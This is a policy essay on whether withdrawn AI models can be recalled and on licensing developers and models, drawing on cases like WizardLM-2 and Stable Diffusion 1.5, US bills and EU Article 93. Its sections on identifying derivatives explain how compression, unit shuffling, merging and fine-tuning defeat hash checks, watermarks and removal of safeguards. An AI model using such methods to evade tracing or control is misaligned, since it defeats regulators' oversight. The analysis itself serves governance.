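Several people downloaded the models during those few hours and put them back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. A user called alpindale re-uploaded the largest one, and that page was still up in July 2026. Companies that run models for customers also kept their copies. OctoAI continued to serve the largest model under another name, ran the missing test itself, and published the results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B*.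 DeepInfra's product page *WizardLM-2-7B* (2024) still listed the smallest model in April 2026, so customers could use it without downloading it.

Eleven days after the release, the GitHub user ethanc8 posted *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (2024), a list of copies, because the team seemed to have deleted its older models as well. ethanc8 had not checked the copies against the originals, and said so. Users can check a copy themselves if someone has recorded a digital fingerprint of the original file. Otherwise they have to trust whoever uploaded it, so a withdrawal can leave people with less reliable copies than the ones it removed.

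Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because the company had skipped a test, not because a test had found a problem. Hosts might have dropped a model with a known, serious fault sooner.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in 2022, and it was online for about two years. Stability AI, the company behind other versions of Stable Diffusion, called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to take the model down, then dropped the request, according to the discussion thread *Legal issue(s)*.

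In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, a huge index of online images used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to sexually explicit images of children. LAION withdrew the index and released a cleaned-up version eight months later. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to stop distributing the "tainted models". Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024, days after David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher, asked why it was still available. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

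By September 7 a community account on Hugging Face was offering the same model. In November 2025 that account's page, *SD v1.5*, showed 2.36 million downloads, and another 476,000 for a companion model that fills in missing parts of an image. Hugging Face's counts include repeated and automated downloads, so the number of people was probably far lower, but the copy had plainly replaced the original.

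### VibeVoice

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers. Microsoft removed the code on September 5. It wrote in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent".

In response to actual misuse, Microsoft also took down the weights of the largest version, which has about seven billion of them. A community mirror, *vibevoice-models*, still offers them from a copy uploaded on September 4, the day before Microsoft announced the removal. Microsoft left a smaller version up, and its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still included that version in July 2026, with about 35,000 downloads showing.

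### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai is a site where people share image models, many of them small add-on files that adjust a general model to draw one particular person. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804, about 15 percent, imitated real people. Some users made sexual images with them without the subjects' consent. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban all models that imitate real people.

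Civitai gave uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models. When it hinted at the change earlier that month, users began organizing an archive on the chat service Discord, and the announcement sped them up. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. That is about one for every seven in the earlier survey, but the share that survived is uncertain because the survey took place before the ban and people may have saved copies elsewhere. The notice was fair to uploaders, but it also gave archivists time to copy the models. WizardLM-2 was withdrawn without notice, and copies of it survived too.

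The models had moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, which had stricter rules. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), written before Civitai's ban, noted that Hugging Face already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented, while Civitai had no explicit rule against models of identifiable people. Hugging Face appeared to act mainly when somebody complained.

### How much survives removal

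In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) later counted copies on a larger scale, searching eight sites for image models advertised for uses that at least one major site prohibits or restricts, such as sexual images or copyrighted characters. They found 23,947 such models, of which 9,760 (41 percent) were copies that one site had taken from another. One archive listed 8,318 of the models, including 997 that had come from Civitai but were no longer there.

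The archive also grew abruptly after Civitai first tightened its content rules on April 23, 2025. Nearly four-fifths of the archive's April listings date from the next day. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a migration, although one large automated import would look the same. Developers kept uploading such models to Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Its researchers followed links on 4chan to models for making sexual images. Of the models shared through one archive, 63 percent had been deleted from their original site at least once and could still be downloaded. The gap between 12 and 63 percent probably reflects where the researchers looked, since people are most likely to post a link to an archive when the original is gone. Neither figure measures the share of withdrawn models that survive,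 because both studies started from models that were still available and missed any that had vanished.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 language models that people had altered to remove their safety training, and 8,164 compressed copies of them, about 2.4 for each. Three accounts had made 52 percent of the copies. One of these accounts, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Its disappearance removed about 11 percent of the copies at once and left more than 7,200 under other accounts.

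Derivatives also remain after the models they come from are deleted. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) identified 33,870 models that others had built on and found that 1,612 of them, about 5 percent, had been deleted. The models built on them were still listed. A derivative normally contains everything needed to run it, or needs only a base model that is available elsewhere, so deleting the parent doesn't disable it.

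The copies are less scattered than these totals suggest. Wang and colleagues traced the archive's links to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. If Hugging Face removed those files, many of the archive's links would stop working. But people do keep duplicates, and two of the Hugging Face collections held identical sets of 9,982 files.

### The arithmetic of getting every copy

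If N copies of a model exist and a recall removes each one independently with probability f, then N(1 − f) copies survive on average. The probability that the recall removes every copy is f^N.

If a recall has a 99.9 percent chance of catching each of 10,000 copies, ten copies survive on average. The chance that none survives is about 1 in 22,000.

| Chance of removing each copy | 100 copies: average survivors | 100 copies: chance that none survives | 10,000 copies: average survivors | 10,000 copies: chance that none survives |
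|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 100 | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9999% | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

A recall can work while there are few copies. A developer that has given its weights to a few cloud partners can reasonably expect to get every copy back.

Real copies are not independent, which can help or hurt the regulator. If all 10,000 were on one site, that site could remove them all at once. But some copies are much harder to reach than others. Suppose a recall is certain to remove 9,990 copies and cannot remove the other ten, which are on hard drives nobody knows about. The average removal rate is still 99.9 percent, but the chance of removing every copy is zero.

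Nobody knows how many copies of a withdrawn model survive. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer can't monitor downloaded copies, so it can't count the ones still running. The number also changes over time. If every copy were duplicated once a month, ten copies would become more than 10,000 within ten months.

Recalls of physical products can work while reaching far fewer than 99.9 percent of items. In the United States, owners bring in about two-thirds of recalled cars for repair, and recalls of cheap household goods often reach fewer than one in ten of the items in people's homes. But a repaired car stays repaired, so if a recall fixes 7,000 of 10,000 cars with a bad brake part, 7,000 fewer cars can crash because of it, and the other 3,000 are eventually scrapped. Removing 7,000 of 10,000 copies of a model, by contrast, may achieve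 very little, since anyone who wants the model can get it from one of the remaining 3,000.

Even organizations that favor publishing weights accept that a developer cannot withdraw them afterward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was written for Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Under the framework, developers should suspend a release if the model's risks are unacceptable. If a developer discovers this only after publishing the weights, the framework offers no way to withdraw the model and relies on measures by others in the wider ecosystem.

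### Casual users

An incomplete withdrawal can still do some good. Someone who finds a dead link may give up, and the model no longer turns up where people usually look. On Civitai, creators of celebrity models also lost an audience and a leaderboard that ranked them. About 80 percent of the Hugging Face collections behind the archive have no description or an empty one, which makes the archived copies harder for both searchers and moderators to find.

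Withdrawing a model probably does lead some people to give up on getting it, but the evidence is thin, and none of these studies measured how many did. In 2025 a Hugging Face user called aki0327 tried to download Stable Diffusion 1.5, got an error and asked for access on the site's forum. The first reply gave the address of an identical copy. Businesses can remove even that small obstacle by continuing to run a withdrawn model for their customers, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2.

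People who give up on a withdrawn model may turn to another one. OctoAI noted that Mistral had released an official model built on the same base as the largest WizardLM-2 days after Microsoft's release. Newer models sometimes help a withdrawal by making the old model less appealing. ZXC172, who re-uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5, described it in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* as several generations behind newer models.

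How much it helps to make a model slightly harder to get depends on who would misuse it. If thousands of people are making sexual images of classmates or colleagues, some of them on impulse, deterring half of them could spare many victims. But deterring casual users does almost nothing to stop one capable group from using a model to attack a hospital network or design a pathogen, because that group will spend an afternoon looking for a copy. Removal is therefore most useful against harms like those from the models Civitai banned, while the case for licensing the most capable models rests largely on the danger from capable groups.

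### Terms of use that a developer can revoke

The people who re-uploaded WizardLM-2 were within their rights, because Microsoft had released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that lets anyone copy, change and share a work. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* that Microsoft could delete its page but not revoke that permission. Many other developers are in the same position. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4 percent of the top 500 models carried similarly permissive terms.

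Gagnon and colleagues, most of them lawyers or specialists in AI governance, propose license terms that a developer can change after releasing a model. The developer could require users to move to a newer version, prohibit particular uses, or tell users to stop using the model. The group's draft wording can be added to common open-source licenses, with an "M" for "modifiable" in front of the license's name so that users know the terms can change.

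The proposal would limit how developers use these powers, to prevent abuse. A developer would have to use them in good faith to fix a shortcoming, avoid liability or prevent harm to society. It could not use them to start charging for a free model or to single out a competitor, and any change would have to apply to all users. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to pass on the notice too. Users would get time to comply. In one of the paper's examples, a developer releases a model that analyzes body movement to prevent workplace accidents, then learns that others are using it for mass surveillance. The developer prohibits that use for everyone and gives users 30 days to comply.

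*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) includes sample license terms that let a developer respond to a prohibited use by demanding that the user return or destroy every copy and certify the destruction in writing. The developer could also trigger built-in instructions that disable the software. A file of weights contains only numbers, so it has no such instructions. A developer could add them to the program that runs the model, but could expect users to switch to a different program.

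If WizardLM-2 had been released under revocable terms, OctoAI and DeepInfra would have had to stop offering it once the notice period ended. They would probably have complied, because companies with customers and lawyers generally prefer not to break their suppliers' terms. A regulator could also order a developer to use its power to revoke. The draft wording seems to allow this, because avoiding liability is one of the permitted reasons for revoking.

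Businesses may avoid models released on such terms, because they could lose a model at short notice and replacing it takes a lot of testing. Gagnon and colleagues answer that many companies already design their products to run on several models, and that some developers might publish more if they could later withdraw what they published.

The bigger problem is reaching and binding the people who have copies. The systems that developers use to share code and models let each user make a full, separate copy that sends nothing back to the developer. Gagnon and colleagues acknowledge that there is no effective "kill switch". They suggest asking users to sign up for a newsletter for notices, although open-source users might resent having to register. Notices also have to pass through chains of derivatives, where some people will have abandoned their projects.

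Even users who get the notice may not be bound by it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) doubts that developers own any copyright in their models, and warns that terms of use may fail to control unwanted uses even if courts enforce them as contracts. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets the file from a stranger, with the terms stripped out, may never have agreed to anything. The people who downloaded Meta's leaked LLaMA weights, for example, had not gone through Meta's approval process. Developers also can't add revocable terms to models they have already published under permanent ones.

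Revocation would work best against companies like OctoAI and DeepInfra, which a developer can identify and sue. The people who moved 5,000 banned models from Civitai to Hugging Face had already ignored Hugging Face's rule on consent, and a revocation notice from the models' original creators would probably not have stopped them.

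## Licensing the developer

A regulator can enforce an order against a company more easily than against an anonymous user, because a company has an address, bank accounts and managers whom a court can punish. A government could therefore license the companies that build AI models instead of licensing each model. No American law requires such a license yet, but several laws and bills impose lesser duties on developers.

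### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, includes sample wording for a law on developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. The law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the rules should be. The options they describe range from a duty to disclose risks to oversight like that of nuclear plants, with site licenses and continuous inspection.

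Proponents of licensing developers argue first that any measure of a model soon goes out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which performs better the longer it computes before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that still beat many leading models at coding. The bill would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that developers were no longer relying mainly on ever-larger initial training runs, which regulators could have tracked. Counting the operations is also contentious, because a law would have to specify whether to include failed training runs and the computing used to produce artificial training data.

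A law could instead name dangerous abilities directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that experts disagree about how to measure such abilities, and that a developer would have a reason not to look for one if finding it brought new duties.

They also argue that some risks don't come from a model's properties. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire a saboteur. Rules about how people use AI would miss these risks too, and could burden ordinary businesses. They suggest that a 2025 Texas bill might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before posting a job on social media.

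Their last premise is that companies change more slowly than models. American law regulates many banks as companies and drugs as products. A drug maker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it ships, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because widely used systems need constant monitoring and the largest developers will probably control most of those systems.

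The comparison with banks suits hosted models. A published model is more like a drug that has already shipped, because its developer can't change the copies people already have. Regulating the company therefore has most of its effect before publication.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. A developer might split its spending among several companies to stay under the threshold, but they think this would be obvious in such a small industry, and courts already know how to look past such arrangements. They take more seriously the possibility that models well behind the frontier will become dangerous. Regulating the biggest spenders would then miss many of the relevant people, and they admit they have no very good answer. Restrictions on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

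Copying creates two further problems. A developer that relied on distillation might spend too little to reach the threshold. And under the sample wording, a developer that published a model and then cut its budget would no longer be covered by the rules about a year later, while people went on using the model.

### Laws and bills that attach duties to developers

Legislators have mostly combined the two approaches, using training computation to decide which developers to cover and money to decide how much each must do.

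California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

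Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 (*New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, PYMNTS, 2026). She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act requires the same kind of framework as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

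New York's law also has a requirement that resembles a license. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement mainly covers the company's identity, contact details and ownership. Unlike an applicant for a reactor license, the developer does not have to show that it is competent or that its model is safe. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) puts the penalty for not filing at $1,000 a day. Over a year that is $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the requirement covers.

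The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the work. The companies have since promised to hire their auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The audits themselves have no deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

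In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to publish risk frameworks and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The full draft has not advanced, but on July 23 its sponsors introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The House referred that bill to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

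The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets up three tiers of developer. Developers in the bottom tier must report incidents and publish a safety report with each new frontier model. Large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement, publish a risk framework and hire someone to audit their compliance with it. Very large developers must have an independent verifier assess, at least every six months, whether their safeguards are good enough.

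The table compares whom each measure covers and what the government could take away.

| Measure | Who it covers | Largest civil penalty | What the government could revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations; the framework duty starts above $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million per violation | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | Mainly frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Nothing |
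| White House accord | The six companies that signed | None | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | $1 million a day | No developer license reported |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations. Over three years, "large" means over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; "very large" means over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Verifiers' licenses |

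The FRONTIER Act would license only the verifiers. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's license if, for example, the verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The developer would then need a new verifier, but its models could keep running.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model, or the model's use, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Of the five measures, this comes closest to the NRC's power over Peach Bottom, but the suspension would be temporary. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding of imminent risk. Under these limits, keeping Peach Bottom shut for as long as the NRC did would have taken at least seven renewals.

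Another weakness is that the department could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, officials would have to ask Congress to lower it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and says the three leading developers have each weakened or worked around their own commitments. The FRONTIER Act only partly answers this objection. It would fine a developer for not telling its verifier how it plans to fix a problem, but it leaves later regulations to set when the developer must fix it.

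A proposal in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, would create an industry body whose rules bind every frontier developer, under a government supervisor. FINRA, the equivalent body for American stockbrokers, can expel a firm, and a firm generally needs to be a member to deal with the public. If an AI body had the same power, membership would in effect be a revocable license.

### What revoking a developer's license would do

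Suppose a government licensed developers, then revoked one company's license for lying about its safety tests. The company has a hosted model, a copy of that model running at a cloud partner, and an older model that it published two years ago.

When a developer loses its license, its hosted model stops first, for every customer at once. But the developer still has the weights, which remain worth stealing, and has less income to pay for guarding them. None of the five AI measures has an equivalent of decommissioning, which keeps a reactor's owner under license until the site is clean. The regulator would have to order the developer to delete the weights or keep them secure, and then send inspectors. They could confirm that a particular server was empty, but they couldn't rule out another copy elsewhere.

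The cloud partner's copy may not stop automatically when the developer loses its license, because the partner has no such license itself and its contract may let it keep running the model. The regulator could forbid anyone to offer the model unless its developer is licensed, or require contracts that end when the license does. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders instead bind anyone who knows of the order and acts together with the developer. That probably covers a partner that shares revenue with the developer, if an American court has jurisdiction over it.

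The published model carries on, as WizardLM-2 did after Microsoft deleted it.

Revoking a company's license could leave its published model with less supervision than before. The company remains liable for harm it has already caused, and each user is responsible for what they do with their copy. But if the company's duties came with its license, no one now has to watch for new faults, report incidents or warn users. The regulator could avoid this by ending the company's permission to build and offer models while keeping its duties in force, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with the owner of a closed reactor, though this works only while the company has money and staff.

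Licensing a developer may do more good through the threat of withdrawing the license. A company that earns billions from a hosted model has a strong reason not to publish something reckless if it could lose that business as a result. The threat is much weaker against a developer that makes little money from hosting.

### Foreign developers, dissolved companies and sales

An American regulator could bar a foreign developer from selling access in the United States and fine the developer's American business, if it has one. The regulator could not easily inspect the developer's offices or check its spending, and the dispute over DeepSeek's training costs shows how unreliable public figures can be. Even if the government had barred Moonshot from selling access, the maker of Cursor would still have had its copy of Moonshot's model.

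If a developer dissolves, the regulator may have no license holder to give orders to, and the developer's unpublished weights become an asset that creditors will want to sell. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind a developer's successors, if it has any. A law could require developers to set money aside, as reactor owners do, and to name someone to guard or delete the unpublished weights.

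Selling a reactor requires the NRC's consent. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that sold a frontier model would only have to renew its disclosure statement by the day of the sale. The department would learn about the sale but could not use the filing to block it. The buyer might not have to file anything, at least until it trained the model further, because the bill defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model or started to.

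Requiring consent would close that gap, but the seller could still keep a copy, and the regulator would have to take the seller's word that it had deleted every file.

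## Licensing the model, and deciding which copies count as the same model

A regulator could license each model, either in addition to the company that built it or instead of it. The license would have to specify which model it covers. A county and a unit number were enough to identify the reactor Peach Bottom Unit 2, because nobody could quickly build a slightly different version and run it elsewhere. People alter AI models all the time, and the altered copies are often the ones a regulator would most want to reach, because a little further training can remove a model's safeguards.

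### Identifying an exact file

A license could identify a model most precisely by its cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from every bit of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit number whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same number, and nobody knows how to construct two different files that share one. If the license included the hash of the approved weights, an inspector could check whether the file on a developer's server was the approved one. The check wouldn't prove that the developer uses that file to answer customers.

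A hash is little use against anyone who wants to avoid a match. Changing the last digit of one weight out of 70 billion gives the file a completely different hash but leaves the model's answers practically the same. Honest users also change the hash when they save the weights in another format or split them across several files. A ban on a particular hash would catch only people who had copied the file unchanged. Many people do that, and a host could find all of their copies automatically.

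### Compression, further training, merging and distillation

Compressing a model changes nearly every number in its file but changes the model itself very little. A program that stores each weight in four bits rounds it to the nearest of only 16 values available within each small group of weights. The leaked Mistral model was compressed this way. When another user converted it back to the larger format, the lost precision was not restored. The conversion produced a third file with a third hash, though almost everyone would call all three files the same model.

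Further training usually changes many of a model's weights slightly. It can also leave the original file untouched and store the changes in a small add-on, like those shared on Civitai. The base model's hash then stays the same. The add-on contains none of the base model's weights, but it doesn't work without them. A regulator that banned the base model would have to decide whether to ban its add-ons too.

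Merging combines two models, usually ones that descend from the same base. In the simplest method, each new weight is an average of the two old ones:

w = a × w₁ + (1 − a) × w₂

When a = 0.5, the two parent models contribute equally to the merged model, and a regulator may have withdrawn only one of them. The value of a doesn't show which parent's abilities the merged model kept.

A distilled student need not share a single weight with its teacher.

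Instead of comparing hashes, a regulator could measure how close two sets of weights are. This works for compressed and lightly retrained copies, but somebody can defeat it by shuffling the units inside a layer, which have no natural order. If the connections on either side are shuffled to match, the model gives the same answers, but its weights are in different places in the file. For a layer of 4,096 units, the number of possible orders has about 13,000 digits. A simple comparison of the two files would miss the match, though an investigator can often undo the shuffle by matching the units up again.

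| What someone does to the model | Same hash? | Similar weights? | Similar answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies it exactly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compresses it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trains it a little further | No, unless the changes are in an add-on | Yes | Mostly, except where the training aimed to change them |
| Merges it with another model | No | Partly, to both parents | Partly |
| Distills it | No | No | Often, on the subjects the distiller asked about |

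### When an altered model becomes a new one

Legislators have mostly counted computation instead of making these comparisons. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that built it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) said that someone who alters the model also becomes a provider if the alteration uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The law firm Freshfields notes that anyone who can't find out or estimate the original figure must use a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations if the original is in the "systemic risk" class, which covers the most capable models, and a third of 10^23 if it is not.

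A third of the original training compute is a high threshold. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone altering it would need to use nearly 1.3 × 10^25 to become a provider. A third of OpenAI's reported spending on training GPT-4 would be $26 million. The European Commission intended the threshold to be high. According to its *General FAQ*, people who alter models should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then their duties cover only what they changed.

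The limit does not apply to the original developer. Its later training counts as part of the same model however much computation it uses, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. If a license followed this rule, it would carry over to every update. That would save a lot of paperwork, but the tests that justified the license might have been run on a much weaker model than the one in use.

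The one-third rule does not depend on how dangerous a change is. Removing safeguards often takes only a few steps of training, as Tse and colleagues note, which is far less than a third of the original computation. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe someone who retrains one of the most capable models on hate speech. If that person does not count as a provider, nobody has to assess the result, because the original developer had no part in the retraining. Hacker and Holweg would keep a computation threshold but add a check on whether the change creates or increases a risk. They would also presume that a model distilled from one above a threshold has inherited its abilities, unless there is evidence otherwise.

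Their test covers the right cases but is harder to apply. A small company can work out how much computation it used, but most people who alter models lack the expertise to judge risk. Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance options for small firms, which would help honest ones, but someone who strips out safeguards on purpose will not file a risk assessment under either rule.

Under the fixed thresholds in California's vetoed SB 1047, a retrained copy of a covered model would have become a covered model in its own right if the retraining took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, it would have counted as a "derivative" of the original. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, the European limit of one third is 3.3 × 10^25, almost the same as California's compute threshold. For one trained with 10^27, the European limit is about eleven times California's.

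Both rules were meant to settle who has duties for an altered copy. A regulator withdrawing a model needs to know whether its order covers the altered copy. A high threshold helps here, because nearly every altered copy still counts as the original. This would have mattered little under SB 1047, which required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" but defined that to include only the models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

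### Testing whether one model descends from another

An order that covers derivatives does little unless the regulator can recognize them. People who build on a model often say so on the new model's download page, but someone evading a ban would not, so the regulator would need a test that doesn't depend on disclosure by the developer.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether one model descends from another using only their answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect and its supposed parent and counts how often their outputs match. Because unrelated models also agree some of the time, the tester also compares the parent with control models known not to descend from it, and checks whether the suspect matches the parent significantly more often than the closest control does.

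Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control agrees on 450. The gap is 17 percentage points, nearly eight times its standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance is a very poor explanation. If the suspect had agreed on only 460, the gap would be 1 point, which chance could easily produce, and the tester could not conclude anything.

The researchers tried the test on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights. Between 90 and 95 percent of the models it flagged were derivatives, and it found 80 to 90 percent of all the derivatives in the set. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many weights, so these rates may not hold for them.

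Those rates are good enough for investigating one suspicious model, but searching a whole site is much harder. A host might have a million models, 1,000 of which descend from a withdrawn one. A test that finds 85 percent of derivatives would catch 850 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others, that would add 9,990 unrelated models, more than nine in ten of all those flagged. The host would need a second check before removing anything.

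Similarity also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and concluded that Huawei had built on Qwen, which Huawei denied. A regulator relying on such a test could expect the same dispute in court, with expert witnesses on both sides.

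### Watermarks in the weights

A developer can make it easier to prove that a copy descends from its model by hiding a mark in the model before release. *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) does this with a secret table of random numbers. Multiplying the table by certain weights gives a row of numbers, and the sign of each number stands for one bit of a message. During training, a small penalty adjusts the weights until the signs match the developer's message. Anyone with the table can read the message later.

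False alarms are almost impossible with a long message. An unrelated model gets each bit right half the time, so out of 256 bits it matches 128 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. If the tester required 200 matches, an unrelated model would have to score nine standard deviations above its average to cause a false alarm.

The greater danger is that the watermark disappears. Uchida and colleagues found that theirs survived further training and could still be read in full after they deleted 65 percent of the weights. But their networks classified small images and were tiny by today's standards. The tester also needs the suspect model's weights, which the operator of a hosted service would not hand over unless ordered to.

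Other watermarks are in the text a model writes. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues used a secret rule to sort the possible next tokens into favored and unfavored ones at every step, then made the favored ones slightly more likely. If a quarter of tokens are favored, an ordinary 200-token passage contains about 50 of them. A detector that flags passages with 75 or more would wrongly flag about three human-written passages in 100,000.

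Watermarking outputs suits hosted models because the program that runs the model adds the watermark, and someone with a downloaded copy can use a program that doesn't. Tse and colleagues say that output watermarks, and fingerprints meant to trace derivatives, are harder to sustain once weights are public. Developers also can't add a mark to copies that people have already downloaded.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

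The European Union has the broadest power aimed at models themselves. *Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request that a provider meet its ordinary duties under the act, or reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The text attaches no such condition to withdrawal or recall.

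The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the models, prefers to start with informal discussions with the provider, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's briefing. If those fail, the office can demand documents and then access to the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows that access to include the weights and the infrastructure the model runs on. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests.

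Before requesting a measure, the EU AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Otherwise it requests the measure. A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers to demand documents, test models and impose fines among the most extensive that any government has claimed over leading AI.

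The Commission can move faster in an emergency. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, it may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that the provider appears to have broken the act. The NRC can shut a reactor at once even if there has been no violation. If a provider had met all its duties and its model then turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could not use its emergency power, though it could still make an ordinary request under Article 93.

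Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini. On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

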